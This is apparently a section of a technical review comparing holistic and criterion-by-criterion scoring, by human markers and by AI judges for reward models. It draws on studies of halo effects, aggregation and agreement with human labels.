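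This experiment is unusual because the teachers combined the parts themselves, so a formula cannot explain the result. But the parts were pieces of work, not qualities such as grammar or argument. A reward model that followed this approach would score each paragraph of an answer rather than its accuracy and clarity. The first group also had a semester to get used to the pupils and the grading scale.

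Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, found no benefit from scoring parts separately. Two assessors marked each undergraduate essay, and each gave it both an overall mark and a set of marks for its parts. Marks did not differ significantly between the two methods. Experienced assessors came closer to the final agreed grade than inexperienced ones with either method. One weakness is that an assessor who had already decided on an overall mark of 65 could easily make the parts come out near 65.

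Results like these are hard to combine, partly because "rubric" is used for so many different things. Ellison (2026) makes the same criticism of research on university marking in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*.

Some educators think markers shouldn't start with the parts. In a keynote at the University of Alberta, Royce Sadler argued that marking against criteria fixed in advance has weak theoretical backing and often produces unsound judgments. Sadler would have the marker judge the work as a whole and then give reasons for that judgment. Criteria fixed in advance can't cover a merit that nobody expected, and two good essays may be good for different reasons. The "Other Point(s)" item in CE-RM addresses this worry in a small way. The strength of Sadler's objection depends on the task, since it is much easier to list in advance what a dosage calculation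 needs than what a good poem needs.

### Choosing between two essays

Comparative judgment is a form of holistic judgment that doesn't use ratings. Markers see two essays and say which is better, much as annotators do with two answers, and a version of the Bradley–Terry formula turns their choices into a scale.

In *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* (Sievers, 2023), 135 psychology students judged 30 short essays, some with a single overall score, some with a rubric and some by choosing between pairs. Reliability was low to moderate for both kinds of rating and high for the pairwise choices. However, Sievers had to use different statistics for the ratings and the choices and warns that they may not be comparable, so the difference may not mean that people are better at comparing than at rating.

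The reliability of comparative judgment also depends on the number of comparisons. Sievers cites an earlier meta-analysis in which each essay needed about 13 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9. A dataset that compares each answer only once or twice will have less reliable rankings, and the reward model has to make up for this by learning from similar answers. In another study that Sievers reviews, a rubric was more reliable than paired comparisons, possibly because the markers using the rubric made more judgments per essay. That fits the suspicion about the scientific talks, since collecting more numbers per item makes the result steadier, whatever the numbers describe.

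Markers can also rate a whole text more consistently without splitting it into parts. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* (2023) describes a method in which markers compare each text with a few example texts of known quality. The resulting scores agreed with both overall and part-by-part scores, and were less affected by differences between markers.

### Why several noisy ratings can be better than one

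Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, worked out how random errors in separate judgments carry through to a total, and when the total is steadier than one overall judgment. The simplest case is an average of $k$ ratings. Suppose each rating is off by a random error with variance $s^2$, and the errors in any two ratings have correlation $r$. The sum of the ratings has $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the average:

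$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + (k-1)\,r)}{k}$$

The table gives the result as a multiple of $s^2$.

| Number of ratings | Independent errors ($r = 0$) | Correlated errors ($r = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Averaging four ratings removes three quarters of the error variance if their errors are independent, but less than a third if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more attributes then hardly helps, because at least 60% of a single rating's error variance always remains. Errors are correlated when the same mistake affects every rating. For example, an annotator who is impressed by an answer's confident tone may rate it too high for accuracy, clarity and completeness, which psychologists call the halo effect.

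Whether rating the parts is worthwhile also depends on how noisy a single overall rating would be. If the overall rating also has error variance $s^2$, the average of four attribute ratings is less noisy in both columns. That advantage can disappear if attributes are harder to rate than the whole. When the attribute errors have a correlation of 0.6, it disappears once each attribute rating has about 1.43 times the error variance of the overall rating. When the errors are independent, it disappears at four times.

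Ravinder (1992), in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, tested this on people. Two groups evaluated options both as a whole and by rating and weighting each attribute separately, then repeated both evaluations later. One group's options had three attributes and the other's had five. In both groups, the weighted totals changed significantly less between sessions than the overall ratings did.

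The number of attributes made no significant difference. If errors were independent and everything else stayed the same, going from three attributes to five should have cut the error variance by 40%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall by only 7%, which could easily go undetected in a small experiment. Correlated errors are one possible explanation. Another is that people rate or weight each attribute less carefully when there are more of them.

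Overall judgments aren't always noisy. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987), people judged policies for controlling air pollution that differed in cost, illness and deaths. Their direct judgments of the outcomes were quite stable over two weeks, so averaging would have less noise to remove.

Averaging ratings reduces only random error. If a rubric for medical answers omits the dose, averaging its ratings makes the score more consistent, but the score still doesn't reflect whether the dose is right. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the ratings share, because if four ratings are all two points too high, their average is too.

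### One attribute for each evaluator

Having different people rate different attributes can make errors less correlated. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, compared two ways of dividing the work when a formula will combine the ratings. Each evaluator could rate a few applicants on every attribute, or rate many applicants on one attribute, such as the essay.

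They expected the second arrangement to help evaluators learn what counts as high or low. To test this, they told 200 online workers that 1,000 applicants had scores between 0 and 300, without saying how the scores were spread. The workers saw some of the scores and had to place each one in the right fifth of the whole group. Those who saw five scores were off by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 were off by 0.84. The workers who saw 20 scores also gave more accurate final answers for the last five than for the first five.

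This supports giving one person many answers to rate for clarity, but the workers saw only numbers. They didn't have to read an essay or decide what clarity is, and no one rated more than one attribute. The rest of the comparison comes from mathematics and simulations.

One of those results concerns two evaluators scoring applicants on two attributes, where one evaluator gives zero to every applicant from a disadvantaged group. If each evaluator takes half the applicants, the best disadvantaged applicant has an even chance of being assigned to the biased evaluator and ruled out. If each evaluator takes one attribute, every disadvantaged applicant loses half their total, so the best of them wins only by being more than twice as good as the best applicant from the other group. Dividing the work by attribute spreads the harm across the whole disadvantaged group. Wang, Baharav and colleagues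 show that the better arrangement depends on how far the best applicants stand out from the rest.

An evaluator who rates everything about one applicant can save effort by skipping the essay when the grades are hopeless. In the simulations, this reduced accuracy only slightly when the attributes were strongly correlated. An annotator rating a whole answer about heat pumps could likewise stop after finding that it has the physics backwards, but one who rates only clarity would not know to stop.

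### Parts first, verdict last

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Lovallo and Sibony, proposed a compromise for business decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. People rate the parts first, then use their own judgment to reach a final verdict. For example, a board might use it to decide whether to buy another company.

The team investigating the purchase first lists a handful of key topics, such as expected savings and the quality of the management. It writes a chapter on each and ends it by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter favors the deal, "leaving aside how important this topic is", which keeps the score separate from the weight. The board then goes through the ratings one at a time and may change them. Nobody may comment on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless something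 disqualifying turns up, such as accounting fraud. After that, the board discusses the whole deal and votes. Kahneman told The Washington Post that an essential purpose of the procedure was "to delay intuition".

The protocol has no formula. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and a fixed formula doesn't let the criteria interact. Make-or-break questions should come first, so a board considering a new technology would ask whether it works before discussing its price. CE-RM follows nearly the same order.

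The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army and redesigned its interviews of recruits. Interviewers had been giving one overall rating after an unstructured conversation. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old overall ratings had. Interviewers also gave an intuitive rating after scoring the traits. This rating was useful too, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

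The army result was checked against an outside outcome, which makes it more valuable than most of the research on marking. But the new interviews differed from the old ones in their questions as well as their scoring, so interviewers may have had better information. The result also supports counting a late intuitive rating alongside the average, whereas the protocol lets the late judgment replace the average. Experts in the hiring studies tended to lose accuracy when they did that. Einhorn's pathologists also rated the parts before the whole, and their overall ratings were no use.

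There is less evidence for the protocol itself. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony point to dozens of studies in which structured interviews led to more accurate hiring, but a structured interview doesn't have to delay the verdict as the protocol does. They also describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol, where staff reported more orderly meetings and a few distinctly better investment decisions. But they add that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". The staff's impression is hard to check because the firm has no record of what it would have decided without the protocol.

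### When there is no outcome to check

The best evidence for formulas comes from settings where judgments can be checked against later outcomes, such as how an army's recruits perform. Reward models matter most where there is no comparable outcome to check, as when a developer trains one on condolence notes.

Agreement and self-consistency are still worth having, because noise limits accuracy. Under the usual assumption that errors are random, ratings can't correlate with the truth more strongly than the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.7, and a reliability of 0.81 limits it to 0.9. Higher reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since annotators who scored every answer by counting its words would agree perfectly but often be wrong about which answer was better.

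The closest substitute for an outcome may be the verdict people reach with more time and the relevant facts, which is the standard for normative fidelity. Researchers could have annotators judge the same answers in three ways: as a whole, as a whole after rating the parts, and through part ratings combined by a formula. They could then compare these judgments with the verdicts of specialists who had checked every claim. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of rating the parts, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the formula. The experiments on colleges, talks and essays had no such standard, and most changed more than one of these factors at once.

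## Do AI judges agree with people better when the criteria are separated?

Comparisons of this kind are much cheaper to run on an AI judge than on a person. The same model can rate an answer as a whole and then part by part, with no memory of its first rating. The controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't show a consistent advantage for separate criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) do claim one in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, where they write that breaking instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models", which give one overall score.

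Moving from one score to a checklist can change three things. The judge gets criteria it didn't have before, it assesses each one separately, and a formula combines the assessments into a score. Many studies change two or three of these at once.

### Adding criteria without separating them

Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of giving judges criteria without having them score each one separately. For each of about 3,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, they paired an answer approved by clinicians with a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Judges of several sizes then gave each answer a single overall rating from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. Every judge rated the better answer higher more often with the rubric, and the smallest judges gained the most. This gain did not come from separating the criteria, since the judges gave only an overall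 rating in both cases.

Part of the gain probably comes from the extra information that the criteria give the judge. In a related experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained small models against different judges and tested them on 1,000 other HealthBench questions. A judge with no rubric produced a model that scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. A rubric that another model wrote without seeing the reference answer gave 32.0%, and one written after seeing it gave 35.9%.

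Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation comes closer to the question of separation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating, did best overall. It improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, over training with a judge that had no rubric. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained model, but they found that fixed weights can be brittle. It did worse when they replaced the rubric for each question with four generic criteria: correct, complete, concise and helpful.

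This result supports letting the judge combine the criteria, but it doesn't show why that worked better. The implicit judge may have done better because it was given all the criteria together, because its ten-point scale was finer than yes-or-no verdicts, or because the hand-picked weights in the explicit version were poor. The tests also measured the trained model, not how well the judge agreed with people.

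### The same answers under both kinds of rubric

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely AI judges agree with people in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used three sets of student essays, which people had scored overall and on traits such as organization, and 250 answers to written instructions. Three experts had rated how well each answer followed the instructions overall, from 1 to 5, and answered yes-or-no questions about the individual requirements.

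GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated the same texts in both ways. Huynh and colleagues compared each kind of rating with the human ratings of the same kind using Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if their orderings are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs. Ranges in the table cover the separate essay traits.

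| Texts | Judge | Overall rating | Criteria in separate prompts | Criteria in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.39–0.46 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.48–0.56 |
| Essay set 4 | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.60–0.70 |
| | Llama | 0.70 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Essay set 6 | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.65 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.50–0.65 |
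| Instructions | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| | Llama | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Separate criteria clearly beat the overall rating only for GPT-4o on essay set 1, where they did better on four of five traits. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the overall rubric for that set was unusually complex, so splitting it up made the task easier. But Llama used the same rubric and did better with the overall rating.

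The essay prompts also differed, with 10 to 18 example essays in the overall prompts and none in the trait prompts. Huynh and colleagues ran other versions with three examples each, adding some context to the trait prompts. In those versions, the trait ratings had the higher τ in 8 of 13 comparisons for GPT-4o but in only 2 of 13 for Llama.

Huynh and colleagues partly blame aggregation for the result on instructions, because the share of requirements met weights every requirement equally. The statistic may also be responsible. When human labels are half yes and half no, a judge that gives finely graded scores can't get a τ above about 0.71, even if it ranks every yes above every no. When human labels are spread evenly over five levels, the limit is about 0.89. The gap between 0.54 and 0.46 may therefore reflect the scales more than the judge.

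The experts' own ratings are better evidence that aggregation loses something. The share of requirements they marked as met had a τ of only 0.53 with their overall ratings. GPT-4o reached 0.54 by rating the whole answer, or 0.59 with examples, so a judge that copied all the experts' yes-or-no answers and used the share met as its score would do no better.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, also found better agreement on overall scores. They tested five open models and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall scores, but no more than 0.32 on one collection with trait scores and 0.41 on another. Those collections contained different essays, so the comparison doesn't isolate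 the effect of the rubric.

Agreement also varied widely between traits. In one collection, the model's agreement with people was 0.57 on cohesion but only 0.20 on grammar, where it scored essays about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Replacing a short prompt with full descriptions of each score level raised agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered agreement on traits from 0.32 to 0.24 in the same collection. Because a more detailed prompt can help or hurt, a study that gives one kind of rubric more text could be biased for or against that rubric.

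### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) removed both the difference in wording and the problem of aggregation. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judge answers using the same criterion texts, presented either one per request or all together. In both cases, each judge returned a separate verdict for every criterion. They compared these verdicts with human labels for 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, drawn from seven benchmarks and divided into nine sets.

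Testing three judges on nine sets gave 27 comparisons between scoring the criteria separately and reading the whole rubric at once. The two methods had similar accuracy, to within five percentage points, in 16 comparisons, and another seven were inconclusive. The remaining four showed a significant difference, two in each direction, but only the two that favored reading the whole rubric remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both came from the same set of essays by English learners, where reading the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Across the other eight sets, each judge was about equally accurate with either method. Reading the whole rubric also cost 19 to 45% less.

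The method did affect individual verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent identical whole-rubric requests a second time, 7 to 14% of the verdicts changed. Switching between methods changed another 4 to 10% or so. Some of that additional change may have occurred because the companies updated their models in the eight days between the runs. But separating the criteria did not, on the whole, make the judges agree with people more.

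By contrast, when Huynh and colleagues put all the yes-or-no questions in one prompt, τ fell from about 0.45 to 0.17 because the judges answered yes too often. Those judges were models from 2024. The newer judges reason at length before they answer, which may be why combining the criteria did so little harm in their case.

The effect of separating the criteria also varied across models in *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that read images as well as text and changed only whether the criteria came together or separately. The paper's explanation is that judges are more likely to favor the same answer on every criterion when they rule on all the criteria in one response. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. When Llama 3.3 70B scored texts on 11 qualities at once, the scores rose and fell together, so the researchers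 gave each quality its own prompt.

Separate verdicts can be useful even if they don't improve agreement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that an overall verdict on two answers reveals less about any one criterion than a separate verdict on that criterion would. Suppose a judge weighs $K$ criteria equally, and the answers differ in originality by $\Delta$. That difference contributes only $\Delta/K$ to the overall verdict, and the other criteria can easily hide it. The information about originality shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$, so with five criteria the overall verdict provides about 4% as much as a verdict on originality alone. This loss matters to a developer who wants to teach a model originality. A developer who wants to predict the overall verdict needs to know about the other criteria too.

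### Omissions

A judge that checks an answer claim by claim can miss omissions. Suppose a reference answer says when the US Congress passed the 13th Amendment and when the states ratified it, and another answer gives only the ratification date. Every claim in the second answer is true, so the judge may find nothing wrong with it.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of judging whether a reference fully supports an answer. The judge could break the answer into claims and check each against the reference, rate the whole answer using a short rubric, break the reference into claims and check that the answer covered each one, or break up both. The instructions for the four methods were about equally detailed. The table shows accuracy on 400 answers from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.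 Half the answers were complete, and the other half gave only about half of what the reference contained.

| Judge | Claims in the answer | Whole answer | Claims in the reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer into claims worked worse than splitting nothing, but splitting the reference worked much better. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it checked the claims in the answer, and 87% when it checked the claims in the reference.

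The pattern was different on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions. Checking the claims in the answer was 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than rating the whole answer, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges. Checking one claim at a time may help a judge spot a false statement.

Zhang also tested simpler explanations for the gap on smaller samples. The original claim-checking prompt, unlike the whole-answer prompt, didn't mention completeness. But with a new claim-checking prompt that did ask for completeness, Opus still reached only 78% on ASQA, compared with 88 to 94% for three versions of the whole-answer prompt. Whole-answer judging also kept its lead when Zhang limited the length of the judge's output. A judge that had to fill in the same lists, but wasn't told to break up the answer, still did worse than ordinary whole-answer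 judging. These checks make it unlikely that wording or output length explains the whole gap.

The labels in this experiment came from a rule that incomplete answers count as only partly supported, and people might not apply that rule. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine incomplete ones as fully supported because what they said was correct. Against these labels, the ranking of the methods reversed. Checking the claims in the answer got 54 or 55 out of 60 right, rating the whole answer got 52 or 53, and checking the claims in the reference got 50 to 52. The differences are tiny, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, they show that the method that best matches people's judgments depends on how much people mind omissions.

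The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used list what a good answer should contain, so they work like Zhang's claims from the reference. A judge can use them to catch an omission if the missing item is on the list. A false statement that no criterion covers might not lower the score unless the judge also rates the answer as a whole.

### Turning separate scores back into one

*RARE* (2026) varied both the prompts and the method of combining their results. GPT-5 Nano ranked sentences by quality using one overall prompt, one prompt that listed five criteria, or five separate prompts. With averaged scores, the separate prompts put the best sentence first 23.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the overall prompt and 16.2% for the five-criteria prompt. Combining each sentence's positions in the five rankings, instead of its scores, raised the figure to 33.0% for the separate prompts and 26.2%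 for the five-criteria prompt. Switching from scores to rank positions helped much more than replacing the overall prompt with separate ones.

Aggregation mattered less in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how a formula weighted and grouped them. None of the alternatives gave a consistent improvement. Both results can be right because the two studies tried different kinds of formula. Adjusting weights may have little effect even where switching from scores to ranks helps a lot.

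A third possibility is for the judge to score each criterion and then combine the scores itself, as CE-RM does. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) tested this on search results. The judge scored each result on several criteria, and a further prompt turned the scores into one verdict. The aim was to rank search systems as human assessors would. This method came first in 14 of 36 comparisons, which was more than any other method but fewer than half.

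Methods that help AI judges rate single answers may not help them choose between two, which is the kind of judgment most reward models learn from. In *Judge Anything* (2025), which covered text, images, audio and video, detailed rubrics and checklists generally improved agreement with people on ratings. They didn't improve agreement on choices between two answers, and sometimes made it worse. *Judge Anything* suggests this is because fixed criteria don't suit every pair.

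### How AI judges differ from human raters

The human studies also gave mixed results, and they showed that raters can agree more without being more accurate. AI judges have the same problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using any human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, judges agreed much more with each other than with people. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated replies from AI assistants, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels.

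Unlike a person, an AI judge can start afresh for every criterion. If each criterion has its own prompt, the judge's earlier scores can't affect its later ones. But it still reads the whole answer each time, so a halo effect remains possible.

Giving each attribute to a different person can make errors less correlated, but separate prompts to one model don't provide separate raters, because the same training and blind spots affect every answer. Rao and Callison-Burch compared people's scores with those of three language models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. All four models gave lower scores than people on 25 of 35 criteria, and all four gave higher scores on only two. The language models judged one criterion at a time, so seeing the other criteria didn't cause their lower scores.

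If a judge is equally harsh on every answer, its ranking doesn't change. Errors that affect some answers more than others can change the ranking, and different models often make the same ones. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%, even allowing for shared harshness. Using a different model for each criterion might therefore reduce correlated errors less than using a different person for each would.

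## Are ratings of single attributes independent of the overall impression?

Shared training is one reason why errors are correlated. Another is the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects every score. Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) described this effect in ratings of people. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated 0.64 with the same judge's ratings for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51with physique. The correlation with physique seems too high to reflect real differences among the cadets. Thorndike concluded that raters are "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

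Correlations leave some doubt, since some cadets may really have been better at most things. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson used a stronger test, changing the overall impression while keeping the attributes much the same. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with a lecturer who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed a little between the films, but his face and accent can hardly have changed.

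### When the choice changes the ratings

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) found a related effect in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They asked people to rate features of a job, such as the commute, the office and the salary, and to say how much each one mattered. Later the same people considered two job offers that combined these features. As they leaned towards one offer, they raised their ratings of its features and lowered their ratings of the other offer's features. They also changed how much importance they gave to the features, in ways that favored the offer they preferred. Making one offer's location more attractive also changed how people rated features that had nothing to do with location.

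These changes are called coherence shifts because the ratings and weights come to fit the emerging choice. They began before people had committed to a choice, so they weren't just justifications for a decision already made. The emerging verdict can therefore influence the ratings and weights that a structured reward model would use to calculate it.

Even a one-point shift in accuracy ratings can change which answer wins. In the heat-pump example, answer A won by 7.2 to 6.8 when accuracy had a weight of 0.6. Suppose an annotator leans towards B because it reads well, and so gives A an 8 for accuracy instead of a 9 and B a 7 instead of a 6. B now wins by 7.4 to 6.6 because of the annotator's first impression, even though the formula gives accuracy the most weight.

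### Scoring the whole before or after the parts

If the overall verdict influences the ratings of single attributes, the order in which people give the two might matter. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, tested this with 257 essays by American middle school pupils. One group of readers gave each essay an overall score and then scored six traits, and a second group did the reverse. A third gave only overall scores, and a fourth gave only trait scores. All scores were on a six-point scale, and the table shows some of the averages.

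| | Traits first, then overall | Overall first, then traits | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organization | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Conventions, such as spelling | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Readers who scored the traits first gave significantly higher scores for everything except conventions. Singer and LeMahieu think that the first kind of scoring shapes how readers approach the second. They suggest that a reader who goes trait by trait keeps looking for and finding signs of accomplishment, whereas scoring conventions mostly means spotting mistakes. They recommend giving the overall score first, because it then comes out almost the same as when readers give only an overall score.

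Order can't be the whole explanation, though. The readers who gave only trait scores also had no overall score to influence them, yet their average for ideas was 2.88, compared with 3.22 in the traits-first group. That group had only six readers, who may simply have been generous.

Averages are also a poor way to detect a halo effect. If a good impression raises the scores for weak traits in good essays, and a bad impression lowers the scores for strong traits in poor ones, the averages may not change. The near-identical scores for ideas in the last two columns therefore don't show that the overall score had no influence. One reader who gave overall scores first said she had to remind herself that the scores "did not have to match".

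Ratings of single attributes also influence the overall rating. Readers who had already scored the traits reached their overall scores very quickly, and one described adding the overall score as "like icing on the cake". The mediating assessments protocol delays the final verdict so that it can't influence the attribute ratings, but a delayed verdict may just summarize those ratings and add little to them.

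### Marking errors that the text did not contain

Annotators of AI answers show something similar. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check language models' answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and self-contradiction. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer the model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is bound to be irrelevant, but it should contain no more factual errors or contradictions than the model's other answers.

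The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, and they didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Some of them may have misunderstood what counts as a factual error, since a true description of a kettle looks false when the request was to describe a lamp, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The self-contradiction ratings are clearer evidence that the ratings weren't independent, because self-contradiction depends only on what is in the answer.

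Hosking and colleagues suspect that the annotators who marked errors decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. A separate group gave the overall ratings, so leaving the overall question off the error-marking form is not enough to prevent a halo effect.

Raters' impressions can lead them to miss real errors as well as to see errors that aren't there. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write more assertively or more cautiously. They then carefully labeled a sample of the answers themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. A reward model trained on labels like these would partly learn to reward a confident tone, even if it scored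 accuracy separately.

### Halo in AI judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on AI judges, reports that they often confuse distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. The usual evidence is that scores on different criteria are correlated. As with the cadets, correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect. Pupils who organize an essay well also tend to spell well, so even a perfect judge's scores for organization and spelling would be correlated.

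Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two. The study was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before the data collection. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese essays from practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each on five competencies. A statistical model then worked out what score to expect in each case. Leaving out a term for repeated scoring, it is

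$$\log \frac{P(\text{score level } k)}{P(\text{score level } k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha$ is the severity of the judge, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the competency and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching level $k$. A better essay makes higher scores more likely on all five competencies, and a harsher judge makes them less likely.

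A residual is the actual score minus the expected one. Suppose the model expects a judge to give an essay 130 out of 200 for grammar and 110 for argument, but the judge gives it 160 for both, so the residuals are +30 and +50. If a judge's residuals for different competencies tend to be positive or negative together, the quality of the essays can't easily explain the pattern. The judge's residual halo is the average correlation between these residuals.

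The correlations between the judges' raw scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Their residual halo was much lower, between 0.15 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. Sunkavalli computed the same measure for trained human readers of two sets of English essays and found values between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set and about 0.26 for the other, so the AI judges looked somewhat worse than people overall.

But the people and the AI judges had scored different essays on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the AI judges score the same English essays as the people, the result reversed.

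| | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human readers' scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo was far higher in the second, where the statistical model was fitted to people and AI judges together. Residual halo depends heavily on whose scores go into the model, so figures from different studies aren't comparable. Sunkavalli added the second analysis after seeing the first result, and considers it an open question whether people or AI judges show more halo.

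In another test that was also added later, six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request. The median residual halo across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of them showed a decrease. Instructing judges to treat each criterion separately may not be enough. The joint prompt in *Multi-Crit* included this instruction explicitly, but some models' verdicts still changed when they ruled on all the criteria at once.

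Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used a separate request for each criterion, partly to avoid halo effects, but found this no more accurate overall than showing the judge the whole rubric. Separate requests could reduce halo effects without improving accuracy, because the human labels used to measure accuracy may contain a halo effect too. A judge that shows less of it won't necessarily agree with those labels more.

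An influence on an AI judge can raise some of its scores and lower others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a label identifying who wrote a research proposal raised the scores for overall quality, novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. A general liking would have raised all four. The label seems to have created more specific expectations, which is still a bias but not a halo effect.

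### How much of the verdict do the criterion scores explain?

If a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, researchers can check whether they are consistent. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this consistency schematic adherence and measure it as the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain, written $R^2$. To compute it, researchers fit a formula that predicts the verdicts from the criterion scores and is more flexible than a weighted sum because it also lets criteria interact. An $R^2$ of 1 means the criterion scores predict the verdicts perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict them.

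Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, report that the share of variation in a model's verdicts explained by its criterion scores ranged from 10% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model to 74% for GPT-4o-mini, both older models. The other 90% for the DeepSeek model might have come from responding to a quality that wasn't on the list, changing the weights from one answer to the next, or answering inconsistently.

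A judge would have a high $R^2$ if it scored the criteria carefully and then combined them, but also if it picked a winner first and gave it high marks on everything. To tell these cases apart, one also has to know how distinct the criterion scores are. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between the scores for most criteria. These are raw correlations, so real differences in quality account for some of the overlap, but scores that similar add little separate information to a weighted sum.

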